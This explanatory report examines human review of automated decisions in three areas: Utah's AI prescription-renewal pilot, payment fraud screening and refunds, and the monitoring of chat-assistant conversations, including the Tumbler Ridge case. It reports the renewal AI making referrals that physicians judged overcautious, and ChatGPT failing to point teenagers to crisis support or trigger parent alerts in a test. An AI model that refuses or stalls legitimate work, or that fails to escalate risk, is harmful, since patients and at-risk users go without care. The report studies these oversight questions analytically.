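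Such a cautious threshold saves little work. The software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the study. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, though only one of those showed a critical finding. About one in 13 of its "normal" reports was therefore wrong. A hospital where fewer patients are ill would get more correct clearances for each wrong one.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

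In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label on their medicine. The software checks the label against a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It either sends a pharmacy a renewal for up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

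The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces human review in steps.

| Patients | What licensed physicians review |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Medical Economics (2026) reported instead that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test.

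If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of patients with one at 1.2%. After 1,250 patients, the limit would be 0.24%. After that, the monthly audit would find rare errors slowly. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and one of them was dangerous, reviewers would find one every 10 to 20 months.

The results after five months were fairly good. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% to a doctor, and physicians thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

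Doctronic had a second physician review the cases where the first one hesitated. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 97% of the recommended renewals were approved by either the first or the second physician. One physician's approval was enough to count a renewal as appropriate, whereas in double reading for breast screening, one reader's concern is enough to prompt a closer look. Because second physicians did not recheck renewals that the first had approved, their review could only raise the approval rate from the first physicians' 91%.

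The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information its software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the software and the physician could make the same mistake. The state has since started an independent evaluation. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

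### Objections to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, and that a doctor should use it to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That addressed the board's concern about current patients, but not its concern about the later phases.

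In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose renewals without prior review until independent evidence showed they were safe. It argued that the evaluation has to measure whether the software misses important problems, not only whether it agrees with physicians. It also warned of automation bias among the reviewers.

Doctronic's founders answer that "the status quo is the biggest risk", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, and that share includes people who cannot afford the drug.

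The comparison with existing care is still fair. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills using only the pharmacy's records. It also concedes that a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness. The database shows which drugs pharmacies dispensed, but not the patient's kidney function or latest blood pressure.

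The office decided not to require access to full health records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring physician visits and laboratory tests for some other drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban. The original list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the outside clinicians who objected appear to have found a gap that the company and the state's first reviewers missed.

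Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, although the company had told the Associated Press that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. By October 2026 Utah had widened the experiment to include pilots with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Legion's pilot covers some psychiatric drugs, and its software must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. In October the state let an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case (WBAP, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). Officials have about 40 more proposals to assess, according to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

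### Who answers for a mistake

In AI-supported breast screening, the software can influence the decision, but a radiologist still reads every mammogram and remains responsible for that reading. When a laboratory releases blood results automatically, there is no individual reader to hold responsible, but US rules make the laboratory's director responsible for the quality of its results. Laboratories that examine smears must also track each technologist's performance and use it to set that person's workload limit.

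When no clinician looks at a case, whoever made or installed the software has to take responsibility for it. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' errors and carry insurance, and the maker of IDx-DR has said that it does. A missed finding on an automatically reported X-ray could lead to a claim against the manufacturer, the hospital or both.

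Utah's arrangement is less clear. The contract makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system, and leaves patients free to sue. But the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and it later listed changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law there, said courts have not yet worked out how to decide such claims.

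Each renewal carries a doctor's name, and in the contract the state also agreed not to discipline doctors whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Once prior review ends, a pharmacist will see the name of a doctor who may never have looked at the case. The contract requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from AI, and pharmacists can send it back to one of the company's physicians. Without prior review, the pharmacist would be the only professional certain to handle the prescription before the patient takes the drug.

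## Accepted losses, declined purchases and refunds in payments

Unlike a harmful dose of medicine, a fraudulent payment can be undone with a refund. Banks therefore approve nearly all card payments without human review, although they know that some are fraudulent, and repay many of the victims later. They also refuse some legitimate payments to limit their losses.

### From purchase to decision

Suppose someone uses a card to buy a €180 coat online. The shop's payment company sends the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank has a second or two to answer, so software decides whether to approve the purchase.

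The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, in the text released by the Council of the EU (2026), lists the data the bank may use, including the customer's past payments and usual behaviour, the amount and time of the payment, the identity of the shop, and the device and internet address. The software must also take into account lists of stolen card details, known fraud patterns and signs of malware.

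The software uses these data to score how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss on the coat is 18 cents. A two-minute review by an analyst paid €30 an hour would cost €1, so the bank approves the payment and accepts the risk. If the chance is one in 20, the expected loss is €9, and the bank asks for an extra identity check, such as a fingerprint in its app. If the chance is one in two, the bank refuses the payment. These thresholds are invented, and real banks keep theirs secret from fraudsters.

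A buyer at a checkout won't wait for an analyst, so people mainly review payments that can be held. A shop can delay sending an expensive parcel, and a bank can hold a large transfer while someone phones the customer.

### How much fraud gets through

Cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) were used for about 111 billion payments in 2024, or 303 million a day. About 47,000 a day, or one in 6,500, were fraudulent, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Fraud across all types of payment came to €4.2 billion, 17% more than in 2023.

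| Payment type, 2024 | Fraudulent payments | Share of payments | Value of fraud | Share of value | Average fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 17.06 million | 0.015% | €1.3 billion | 0.033% | €76 |
| Credit transfers | 1.17 million | 0.002% | €2.5 billion | 0.001% | €2,155 |
| Direct debits | 74,000 | 0.0004% | €112 million | 0.001% | €1,516 |

The card fraud rate is about twice as high per euro as per payment, because the average fraudulent payment is €76 and the average card payment is €36. These figures count only fraud that went through, so they exclude attempts the software blocked.

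Online and other remote payments made up 18% of card payments but about 83% of card fraud. Of these remote payments, 0.068% were fraudulent, compared with 0.003% of payments made in person. Most remote card fraud involves stolen card details, whereas in most credit transfer fraud the thief persuades the account holder to send the money. This kind of deception accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, and it is harder for software to detect because the account holder makes the payment on their usual device.

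Customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud but about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud. Their share of card fraud losses ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others.

### Fewer checks for firms with less fraud

Under EU law, the amount of checking depends on measured results. For most electronic payments, the customer must pass strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). But a payment firm can skip this step for remote payments that it judges low-risk, under an exemption called transaction risk analysis. The exemption is widely used for remote card payments, particularly in larger markets, according to Cyprus Mail (2025).

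The EU's *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* allows an exemption only if the firm's fraud rate is at or below a limit, the payment does not exceed a set amount, and a real-time check finds nothing suspicious, such as abnormal spending. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits.

| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
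|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Firms calculate the rate over a rolling 90 days, as *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* specifies:

fraud rate = value of fraudulent remote payments / value of all remote payments

The fraud rate calculation includes payments with and without authentication, and it counts a fraud even if the firm recovers the money. The EBA says only the firm that wants to use the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate, so the shop's payment company can qualify even if the customer's bank doesn't.

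Suppose the shop's payment company handles €2 billion of remote card payments in 90 days and €1 million is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can skip authentication on payments of up to €250, including the €180 coat. If fraud rises to €1.4 million, the rate is 0.07%, which is above the limit for payments of up to €250. The company would lose that exemption if it exceeded the limit for two consecutive quarters, as Consult Hyperion (2017) explained when the rule was still a draft. It could then skip authentication only on payments of up to €100, and the buyer of the coat would have to prove their identity.

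The average firm would be in a similar position. In 2024, 0.091% of the value of remote card payments was fraudulent, which is low enough for the €100 limit but too high for the €250 limit.

The rule gives firms a reason to reduce fraud, but because it measures fraud in euros, a firm can have many small frauds and still qualify, as Consult Hyperion noted. The measure also leaves out honest payments that the firm refuses. If the company in the example refused another €10 million of payments, of which €300,000 was fraudulent, its rate would fall from 0.07% to about 0.055%. It would qualify for the €250 limit again, but it would have turned away €9.7 million of honest purchases. The fraud rate does not penalize this, though lost fees and annoyed shops discourage it.

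Authentication seems to reduce fraud. The EBA and ECB found that card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where authentication may not be required, than for domestic payments. But foreign purchases may also be riskier for other reasons. Among credit transfers, authenticated payments had the higher fraud rate, probably because banks authenticate the riskier ones.

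### What the new EU rules change

The new regulation keeps risk-based exemptions but does not set their thresholds, so the current ones could change. The EBA must draft new standards within a year of the regulation's entry into force, including rules for calculating fraud rates and for dividing fraud between the customer's bank and the shop's payment company. The EBA must also weigh fraud risk against convenience, especially for small payments.

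The text is stricter about monitoring and losses. Both the customer's bank and the recipient's firm must check payments for signs of fraud. If the bank can't show that both did so, it must refund the customer. The customer also doesn't bear the loss when either firm skips authentication under an exemption. If the recipient's firm chose the exemption, it must compensate the customer's bank.

None of this is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December and that most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. Those rules will therefore apply from autumn 2028 at the earliest.

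### Honest customers refused

Wrongly refused payments are much harder to count than fraudulent ones. The EBA and ECB report measures fraudulent payments and who bore the losses, but not honest payments that banks refused. The new regulation will require firms to report how often they deny refunds, but its article on fraud statistics doesn't mention wrongly blocked payments. Many widely quoted estimates come from companies that sell fraud detection software, which have an interest in making the problem look large.

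Banks could easily refuse more honest payments than there are frauds, since honest payments are so much more common. At an assumed rate of one wrongful refusal per 1,000 honest card payments, banks in the European Economic Area would wrongly refuse about 111 million payments a year, or 6.5 for every fraudulent payment that got through.

Banks have trouble measuring how often they wrongly refuse payments. When a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the victim usually complains, and developers can use the complaint to train the software. When it refuses a payment, a text message asking "Was this you?" settles some cases, but in the rest nobody finds out for certain whether the payment was honest. The bank could estimate its error rate better by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse and counting how many turn out to be fraudulent. It can run this experiment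 because it can repay the victims, whereas a hospital could not deliberately release doubtful blood results.

A frozen account can do more harm than a refused purchase because it can leave someone unable to buy food or pay rent. In 2022, US regulators fined Bank of America $225 million over its handling of prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the bank had used a faulty automated fraud filter to freeze people's accounts, then given them little recourse when there was no fraud.

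The new EU regulation requires a bank that blocks a card or other means of payment to tell the customer why, unless another law forbids it, and to reassess the block within two business days. Customers must be able to ask for an unblocking at any time, free of charge, and to reach a person at least during business hours. The rules don't limit how long customers can wait to reach that person, and two business days can be a long time to go without money.

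The regulation also makes firms share information about suspected fraudsters. This could help catch criminals who move between banks, but a false suspicion could also follow an honest customer from one bank to another. The regulation therefore forbids firms to close an account or turn away a customer solely because of another firm's information, without assessing it first.

### Refunds instead of prior review

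A refund claim is a form of appeal. For card payments, the usual mechanism is the chargeback. The customer's bank reverses the payment and recovers the money from the shop's payment company, which normally takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence such as proof of delivery. Under card-network rules, the shop usually bears the loss from online fraud unless the buyer was authenticated, in which case the customer's bank usually does.

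US law gives customers 60 days from the statement to report an error on a debit card or bank account. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, though it can usually take up to 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally returns the money in the meantime. Someone who reports a lost debit card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and someone who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can lose everything a thief takes afterwards. These deadlines make the customer part of the detection system. For credit cards, the limit is $50. The protection for unauthorised payments generally doesn't cover payments that customers make themselves after a fraudster tricks them.

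### The UK's mandatory refunds

In the UK, these cases are called authorised push payment (APP) scams. Until October 2024, refunds depended largely on a voluntary code, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) reports that victims recovered about 60% of their losses in the period before the change, and that results varied greatly between banks.

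Banks must now reimburse eligible scam victims up to £85,000 per claim, and can deduct the first £100. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026). The receiving firm therefore has a reason to find and close the accounts that scammers use. The rule also gives both firms more reason to block legitimate payments.

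The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that people made about 438,300 claims in the scheme's first 18 months, of which 301,500 qualified for reimbursement. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. Victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in the qualifying cases. The 88% leaves out claims that the scheme doesn't cover, such as disputes with a genuine seller. Across all claims, the regulator says the reimbursement rate rose from 54% to 65%.

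Critics had worried that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care, but that figure doesn't measure how careful customers were. In a survey described in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, reimbursed victims said they had become more vigilant. This is also weak evidence, because people may overstate their own caution.

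The change in the number of scams is a better test. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to study the reimbursement policy's first year. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the evaluation found that fraud losses had fallen by £73 million a year and that there were about 35,000 fewer scams. It found no evidence of significant moral hazard (people taking more risks because someone else pays). Frontier put the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million after allowing for firms' higher costs.

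The evaluation covered mandatory refunds together with the publication of each bank's record on scams, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from refunds. Frontier Economics also says it can't draw conclusions about long-running scams from one year of data. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, argues that the evaluation therefore undercounts romance and investment scams. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened.

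The planned EU rule is much narrower, requiring a full refund only when a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, using a phone number or other channel that appears to belong to the bank. The victim must promptly notify the bank and report the fraud to the police. Someone who sends money to a fraudster posing as a relative or a police officer gets no refund under this rule.

### Harms that a refund can't repair

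Refunds can replace prior review when the loss is in money, the victim notices it, records show what happened, and someone has to pay. Fraud with a stolen card number usually meets these conditions. The purchase appears on the customer's statement, the bank has a record of it, and the law or the card network's rules determine who bears the loss.

Many automated errors fail at least one of these conditions. A person overcharged by $2 may never notice. Robodebt's victims lost money and the government had records, but the government made the victims disprove the debts. Under the EU text, by contrast, a bank must prove that a customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent before denying a refund. Michigan agreed to repay people whom its software had falsely accused of fraud, but had trouble finding some of them.

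Other losses aren't financial. A woman whose cancer a screening programme missed may receive compensation, but she can't get back the months when treatment might have worked better. UK Finance similarly says that scams can cause psychological harm that a refund does not undo. A bank can release a frozen balance, but it can't reverse an eviction over rent missed during the freeze. When a bank wrongly refuses a purchase, there is no lost payment to refund, so refund rules give banks no reason to avoid the mistake.

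Large losses can also exceed the maximum mandatory refund. A UK buyer tricked into sending a £200,000 house deposit to a scammer could still lose £115,000 after being refunded, while a phone call from the bank before the transfer would cost a few pounds.

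## Automated flags and human escalation in chat assistants

Companies that run chat assistants scan conversations with software and have people review the ones it flags. They do this because a user may discuss an attack with a chatbot before carrying it out, and nobody can reverse an attack the way a bank can repay a victim of card fraud. Like postal keyers and radiologists, these reviewers look for errors, but they also look for users who may hurt someone, even if the assistant answered them well.

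### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT. Software examines what users write and how they behave. Some of its tools are simple, such as blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Others, including reasoning models, are meant to interpret the text.

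Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer examination. If OpenAI bans a user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

Staff investigate a limited number of cases in more depth, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

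OpenAI handles self-harm cases differently. An earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, said the company was not reporting them to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT instead directs people to helplines, friends or emergency services. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may get an alert when the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert doesn't include the conversation.

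OpenAI would need about 7,500 full-time human reviewers to spend ten minutes a week on each of the 1.8 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat without human review when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Ending chats automatically is much faster than human review, but it will also cut off some people who meant no harm.

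### Staffing, delay and errors

OpenAI's description of the process omits the number of reviewers, how long flagged conversations wait, and how often reviewers make mistakes. The earlier post called the reviewers "a small team". The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of messages.

If software flagged one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, reviewers would receive 12,000 accounts a week. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would occupy 100 people full time. The flag rate and review time are guesses, and a flag rate of one in 10,000 would require 1,000 people.

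Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts and rate ChatGPT's replies to help improve the model. This work is separate from safety review, but the contractors are instructed to escalate any safety concerns, so they could catch dangerous conversations that the software missed.

User complaints are another way to find missed cases, if the company acts on them. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, suggests that most complaints about harmful content go unanswered.

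### The Tumbler Ridge killings

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, before killing herself. About 25 others were injured.

Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and the company sent it to human reviewers to decide whether she had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.

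OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. A spokeswoman said a report would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the account did not meet that standard.

Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, according to a letter to the Canadian government from O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police about the first account (Michigan Public, 2026).

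### Detection, judgement and the written threshold

The software detected the first account eight months before the attack, but the system for recognising banned users who return failed. Once a user is banned, the company can no longer see what they would have written. If the person comes back unnoticed, reviewers also lack the history that would make new messages look more worrying.

It is less clear whether human judgement failed. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, some employees recognised the danger, so this was not a case of tired reviewers missing a rare target. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people who were present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations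 team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He also denied that political or public relations concerns play any part in such decisions.

The messages would help settle what reviewers should have concluded. The B.C. government (2026) calls them "explicit, flagged threats", while O'Leary's letter says OpenAI did not identify credible and imminent planning. The province sued OpenAI in September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the company would not give the province the conversations. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether managers misjudged the threat or correctly applied a rule that was too strict.

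The rule looks too strict. People planning violence may not tell a chatbot whom they will attack, how and when. The requirement that a threat be imminent was a particular problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even someone who knew in June that it would happen could have argued that it was not imminent.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Staff can now report a user even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria.

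That suggests the old threshold made the difference, but it is much easier to recognise a killer's messages after the killings. OpenAI could test the new criteria more fairly by mixing old cases that ended in violence with similar ones that didn't, and asking reviewers who don't know the outcomes to decide which ones they would report.

According to the letter, the work with experts began several months earlier, so OpenAI may have changed some of its criteria before the attack. The letter does not mention a review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Whenever OpenAI loosened the criteria, it could recheck accounts banned for violence, much as laboratories recheck a woman's earlier smears. That would be far less work than rechecking every flag.

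Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the killings. British Columbia says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Brandon Sun, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Whether it would have depends on how the Royal Canadian Mounted Police would have responded to a warning about someone who had not yet attacked anyone, and on whether the effect would have lasted eight months.

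Staff can also reverse a correct automated decision. In another lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated the account of a man she feared would kill her, and that employees then restored it. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and the charges against him included communicating bomb threats. He was later found incompetent to stand trial.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about two a day, or one for every six million weekly users over the quarter. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria increased the number. It also didn't say how many accounts or conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them, or how many led to arrests.

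Judging the process requires knowing the precision and catch rate of its referrals. Very different systems could each produce 200 referrals, as these invented figures show.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Real threats among the referrals | 20 | 180 |
| Real threats among all users | 25 | 1,800 |
| Precision | 10% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |

System A finds most of the dangerous users but reports 180 people who pose no threat, while System B rarely reports the wrong person but misses 1,620 dangerous users. OpenAI could estimate its precision if police told it how each case ended. The catch rate is harder to measure because many threats never come to light. But after an attack, investigators could check whether the attacker had used a chat assistant and whether the company had flagged the account.

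OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases. One concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter.

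His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in custody for nearly two months, and a count of referrals would be the same in either case.

OpenAI publishes much larger numbers on child abuse. Its *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. This total is a poor guide to how many threats of violence the company should find, because US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and software can recognise copies of known images. Software can't detect an intention to attack someone by matching it to known material in the same way.

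Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that letting companies regulate themselves is risky, and that the people examining safety systems also profit from them. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the report will cover how well its safeguards work, but Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing bans or referrals by country.

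Other companies' disclosures allow only a limited comparison. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models, which is separate from safety flags. It has also published half-yearly counts of banned accounts and successful appeals. Successful appeals give a rough minimum for the number of people banned by mistake, but no information about the dangerous users a company has missed.

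### A test of alerts to parents

Outsiders can test alerts to parents more easily than reports to police, because they can set up both the parent's and the teenager's accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) did this for Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates media and technology for families. The institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then repeated the tests with the same prompts and kinds of account after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

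Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, so the institute suggested that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager says.

Using history could reduce false alarms, but it would delay help for a teenager who first mentions suicide during a sudden crisis. OpenAI promises parents alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", but many parents would probably assume that these include an explicit statement about suicide.

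The sample is too small to estimate the alert rate precisely. If 13 new accounts each had a one in five chance of producing an alert, there would be no alerts about 5% of the time. The results also don't show whether the software failed to flag the conversations or human reviewers dismissed the flags, though OpenAI could find out from its own records.

After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to direct the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers said they were 13, so the protections for teenagers would not have applied. Three weeks later OpenAI said it had strengthened its age prediction, which now keeps checking for new signals, according to Constantin.

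The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

### The costs of reading and reporting more

OpenAI could miss fewer dangerous users by lowering its thresholds for human review and for police reports. Suppose that a report always prevents an attack, that a missed attack does harm D, and that a wrongful report does harm W. If p is the chance that the user will attack, reporting does less expected harm when:

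p > W / (W + D)

If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful report, OpenAI should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. Among people close to that threshold, it would report about 1,000 for each real attacker. The police could not investigate them all properly, so each report would be less likely to prevent an attack. If reporting a real attacker prevents the attack only one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%.

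Wrongful reports can also do more harm than this calculation suggests. A novelist writing a murder scene or a teenager making a bad joke could face armed officers at the door. The risk is probably greater in countries where police are violent or the government punishes dissent, and OpenAI has users in many of them.

Human review also reduces users' privacy somewhat, even if nobody reports them. The detector in the earlier example had a precision of about 1%, so staff would read about 99 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. OpenAI says its safety reviewers have limited access to user information and must keep it confidential.

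Personal details are hard to remove from the conversations that contractors see when they rate replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the conversations through software that tries to remove identifying information, but the company acknowledges that the software makes mistakes. Cox found that some prompts still contained sensitive details, and that some came with a summary of the information ChatGPT had stored about the user, which could include where the person might live. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversation private. If people learn that strangers may read what they write, those most in need of help may stop confiding in ChatGPT.

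Reviewers can also suffer. Before ChatGPT's launch, workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help train OpenAI's safety systems. One told Time that he had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child, according to Boing Boing (2023). TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* describes Richard Mathenge, who led a team in Nairobi doing this kind of work nine hours a day, five days a week, and was scarred by it.

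Those workers were labelling text for training. Staff who review live accounts also have to decide whether to call the police, and Kwon said they may make "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives".

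## The case for and against keeping human review

Human review costs money, delays correct decisions and can harm reviewers, but it also prevents some serious errors. An organisation can use a break-even test to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits for any group of similar cases.

### A break-even test

Reviewing a case is worthwhile when:

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × K

The left side is the expected benefit, where p is the rate of harmful errors, d is the catch rate, and H is the harm avoided by each catch. On the right, c is the cost of the review, f is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, and K is the harm done by each wrongful reversal.

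In the running example, one decision in 100,000 contains a harmful error. Suppose each error does $100,000 of harm unless a reviewer catches it, and reviewers catch 70% of them. A review takes 30 seconds and the reviewer earns $30 an hour, so each review costs 25 cents. Reviewers also wrongly overturn one correct decision in 1,000, and each reversal does $500 of harm.

benefit = 0.00001 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $0.70

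cost = $0.25 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × $500 ≈ $0.75

Reviewing every decision therefore loses about 5 cents a case, or $5 million a day. Wages make up a third of the cost, and the rest comes from the 100,000 good decisions that reviewers overturn each day. If clearer instructions halved that number, the cost would fall to 50 cents a case and review would gain about 20 cents, or $20 million a day.

The loss becomes a gain if f is below 0.09%, just under the assumed 0.1%. To measure f that precisely, managers would need to check what reviewers did with about 380,000 decisions known to be correct. The result depends just as much on the catch rate. If reviewers caught only 33% of errors, as physicians did with AI-drafted messages, the loss would grow to 42 cents a case.

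The choice of cases matters far more than either. The next table applies the same assumptions to the decisions that the running example's detector flags and to those it passes.

| Cases reviewed | Share with a harmful error | Benefit per case | Cost per case | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 1 in 100,000 | $0.70 | $0.75 | −$0.05 |
| Flagged decisions | About 1 in 1,050 | $66.44 | $0.75 | +$65.69 |
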